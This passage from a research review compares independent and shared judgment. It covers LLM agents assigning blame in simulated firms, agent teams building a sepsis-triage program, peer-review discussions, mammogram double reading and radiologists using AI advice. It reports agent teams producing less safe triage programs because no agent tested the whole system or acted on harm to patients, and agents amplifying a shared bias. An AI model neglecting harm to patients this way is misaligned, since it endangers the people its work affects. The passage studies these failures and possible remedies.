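| Trading, GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 67 | 83 | 34 | 48 |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 20B | 40 | 37 | 67 | 54 | 50 |
| Clinic, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 32 | 63 | 58 | 42 |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS 120B | 32 | 41 | 47 | 45 | 29 |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS 20B | 13 | 29 | 31 | 32 | 19 |

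Writing a private report usually helped. Reading everyone's reports greatly reduced accuracy in the trading firm, and questioning the other agents never brought accuracy back to the level of separate votes. On a third set of 121 cases with short records, none of the steps made a significant difference.

In the trading sessions, a data feed supplied company results from after the simulated date. This was harmless, but many agents mentioned it in their reports. When the agents voted separately, they usually still named the true culprit. After reading the reports, they often kept that accusation but also blamed the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that used the feed. Suppose five of twelve agents correctly blame the Risk Manager and the rest blame nobody. If those five then also blame the analyst, and two others do too, the analyst wins by seven votes to five, although nobody has withdrawn a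 correct accusation.

This is direct evidence that sharing can amplify a bias the judges already have. A single outside judge also tended to blame the analyst, and did so in 36 to 68 of the 85 cases per model where the fault lay elsewhere. With the two larger models, sharing the reports changed the verdict from right to wrong in about half of all trading cases and corrected no wrong verdicts.

Some features of the design made this more likely. The summary listed the parts that several of an agent's peers suspected, much like publishing the result of a first vote, and agents could add a suspect to their ballot without penalty. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest testing a summary without that list and a ballot limited to a single cause. The comparison with the outside judge may also favour the agents, because the number of parts named in the tally was set using the true number of faults.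 That does not affect the comparison between the four versions, which all used the same tally.

Questioning also used many tokens. In the trading firm, the full procedure used four to six times as many tokens as separate votes after private reports, which in turn used 14 to 23 times as many as a single outside judge.

### Mutual critique and shared responsibility

Separate verdicts are a safeguard only if somebody considers the whole question. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents divide the work. In one task, they asked either a single Claude agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager gave each of eight coders one part of the program. No program could meet both the task's safety target and its cost target,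 so the agents had to decide how much weight to give each.

The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team scored about 59 percentage points below the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most about five points with the two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so more capable models were not consistently better or worse in teams.

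Srinivasan and colleagues tried three forms of review, in which dedicated reviewers, fellow coders or the manager had to approve each part. None reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder they were personally responsible for overall safety did not reliably work either. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder with authority to change any part of the program.

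The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these three behaviours. This statistical adjustment does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The behaviours also explained less of the gap for the news recommender.

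These agents were building programs rather than judging a debate, and the study did not vary whether they formed opinions separately. A similar problem could still arise if one judge checked the calculations and another checked the sources, because each could approve its part without anyone considering whether the conclusion follows. Giving every judge the whole case avoids this. A panel that has to divide a case could make one judge responsible for the overall verdict.

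### The first speaker in peer review

Conference reviewers follow an independent-first protocol, since they submit separate reviews before discussing a paper. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first reviewer to speak in the discussion sways the others. They selected 1,544 papers on which the reviewers disagreed at a major machine-learning conference. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for a random half of these papers, and the least favourable reviewer to open it for the rest. They later asked the reviewer at the other extreme to contribute, so that the same people would take part either way.

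The requests changed who spoke first. On a scale from 1 to 6, the opening reviewer had given the paper an average of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second. This difference is not significant, and it is the opposite of what herding would produce. The 95% confidence interval is consistent with a favourable opener raising the acceptance rate by at most about one percentage point. Only a little over half of the discussions began with the intended reviewer, so the effect of actually speaking first could be about twice that.

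Reviewers' scores moved closer together by the same amount in both groups, and the average score hardly changed. Reviewers could read all the reviews before the discussion, so the first comment added little to what they knew. They had also already committed to a score. Either factor could have prevented herding, and the trial cannot separate them because every discussion followed written reviews. The trial is good evidence that the choice of first speaker matters little after an independent round of reviews, but it does not show what would happen without that round.

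Earlier experiments suggest that the first speaker can influence the outcome in other settings. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 1987 study by McGuire and colleagues in which the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than members' prior opinions did. The first speakers in that study chose to go first, so they may also have been the most assertive. In a 1992 experiment by Weisband, first speakers chosen at random had much less influence.

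Closer agreement does not necessarily mean better decisions. In a study of hospital care that Stelmakh and colleagues also discuss, Hofer and colleagues (2000) found that reviewers who talked in pairs agreed more with their partners but no more with reviewers in other pairs. If discussion had led each pair towards the right answer, agreement between pairs should have risen too.

### Second readers of mammograms

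Breast screening allows a large-scale comparison of separate and sequential judgment. In many European programmes, two specialists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some programmes hide the first reader's decision from the second. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, measured what a second reader adds when the first reader's decision is hidden. Across 99,013 Dutch mammograms, the first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82, but also recalled 612 more women.

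*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women in England to compare second readers' decisions when they could and could not see the first reader's. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader had recommended recall, the second did too 74.7% of the time when the first decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader had not recommended recall, the second did so about 2.3% of the time either way. Second readers therefore seem to have copied some recommendations to recall, but not decisions against it.

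In England, a third reader or a group settles disagreements, so copying a recall also prevents another opinion. In a Dutch study, by contrast, every disagreement led to a recall. Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues (2015), in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, alternated the two arrangements by month over 87,487 mammograms. In the table, the cancers caught are a percentage of those that appeared at screening or in the following years:

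| Programme | Recalled, decision hidden | Recalled, decision visible | Cancers caught, decision hidden | Cancers caught, decision visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 3.96% | 4.16% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Netherlands | 3.3% | 2.9% | 83.1% | 75.5% |

Hiding the decision led to more recalls in the Netherlands and fewer in England. Separate reading produces more disagreements, and the programme's rule determines what happens next. In the Netherlands the extra disagreements led to more cancers found and more false alarms, while in England they led to further review. Anyone who uses separate verdicts from AI judges also has to choose how to handle disagreements, since the verdicts only show where they occur.

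The Dutch comparison is more convincing because the same programme used both arrangements, whereas most screening centres in England used only one. First readers there, who had no earlier opinion to copy, also recalled fewer women when the second reader could not see their decision (5.09% compared with 5.35%). Cooper and colleagues therefore cannot rule out that other differences between centres explain part of the result, although they found a similar drop in recalls at the six centres that used both arrangements.

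Seniority may affect how much second readers copy first readers. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) studied a Scottish service where second readers could choose to see the first reader's name and decision. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did. Pairs that agreed more did not find fewer cancers, but the study could easily have missed some harm because it had only 11 readers and no data on cancers that appeared between screenings. It also had no record of which second readers had looked at the first reader's decision.

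### Deciding before seeing an AI's advice

An AI system can take the place of the first reader. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing it and could then revise their answers.

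The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start reported 20% of findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. Among those who had answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The X-ray evidence should differ little on either side of the threshold, so the larger jump in the first group suggests that seeing the flag early made radiologists more likely to follow it.

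Answering first made people more independent but also unwilling to change their minds. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, people who answered first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%), but less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%).

Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% for radiologists who answered first and 91% for the others. Accuracy is a weak measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported none would score 93%. The groups did not differ significantly on other measures either. The AI outperformed the radiologists on most measures, so resisting its advice was not always wise. A provisional diagnosis would have been more valuable with a less accurate system. Recording one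 did not measurably lengthen the task, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest delay.

Other experiments also give mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which predicting before seeing the advice made people slightly more accurate, and another by Buçinca and colleagues in which it made them rely less on wrong advice. Fogliato and others found no difference in an earlier experiment. Most participants in this research have been lay people, who may treat advice differently from specialists. But de Vries and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience, and the least experienced most.

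Asking the same person to answer, read the AI's advice and then reconsider protects against bad advice, but some good advice goes unused. An organiser could instead leave the first answer unchanged and send any case where it conflicts with the AI's to another specialist, as English screening centres do when two readers disagree. That specialist could examine the case before seeing either opinion, though each disputed case would need a third reading.
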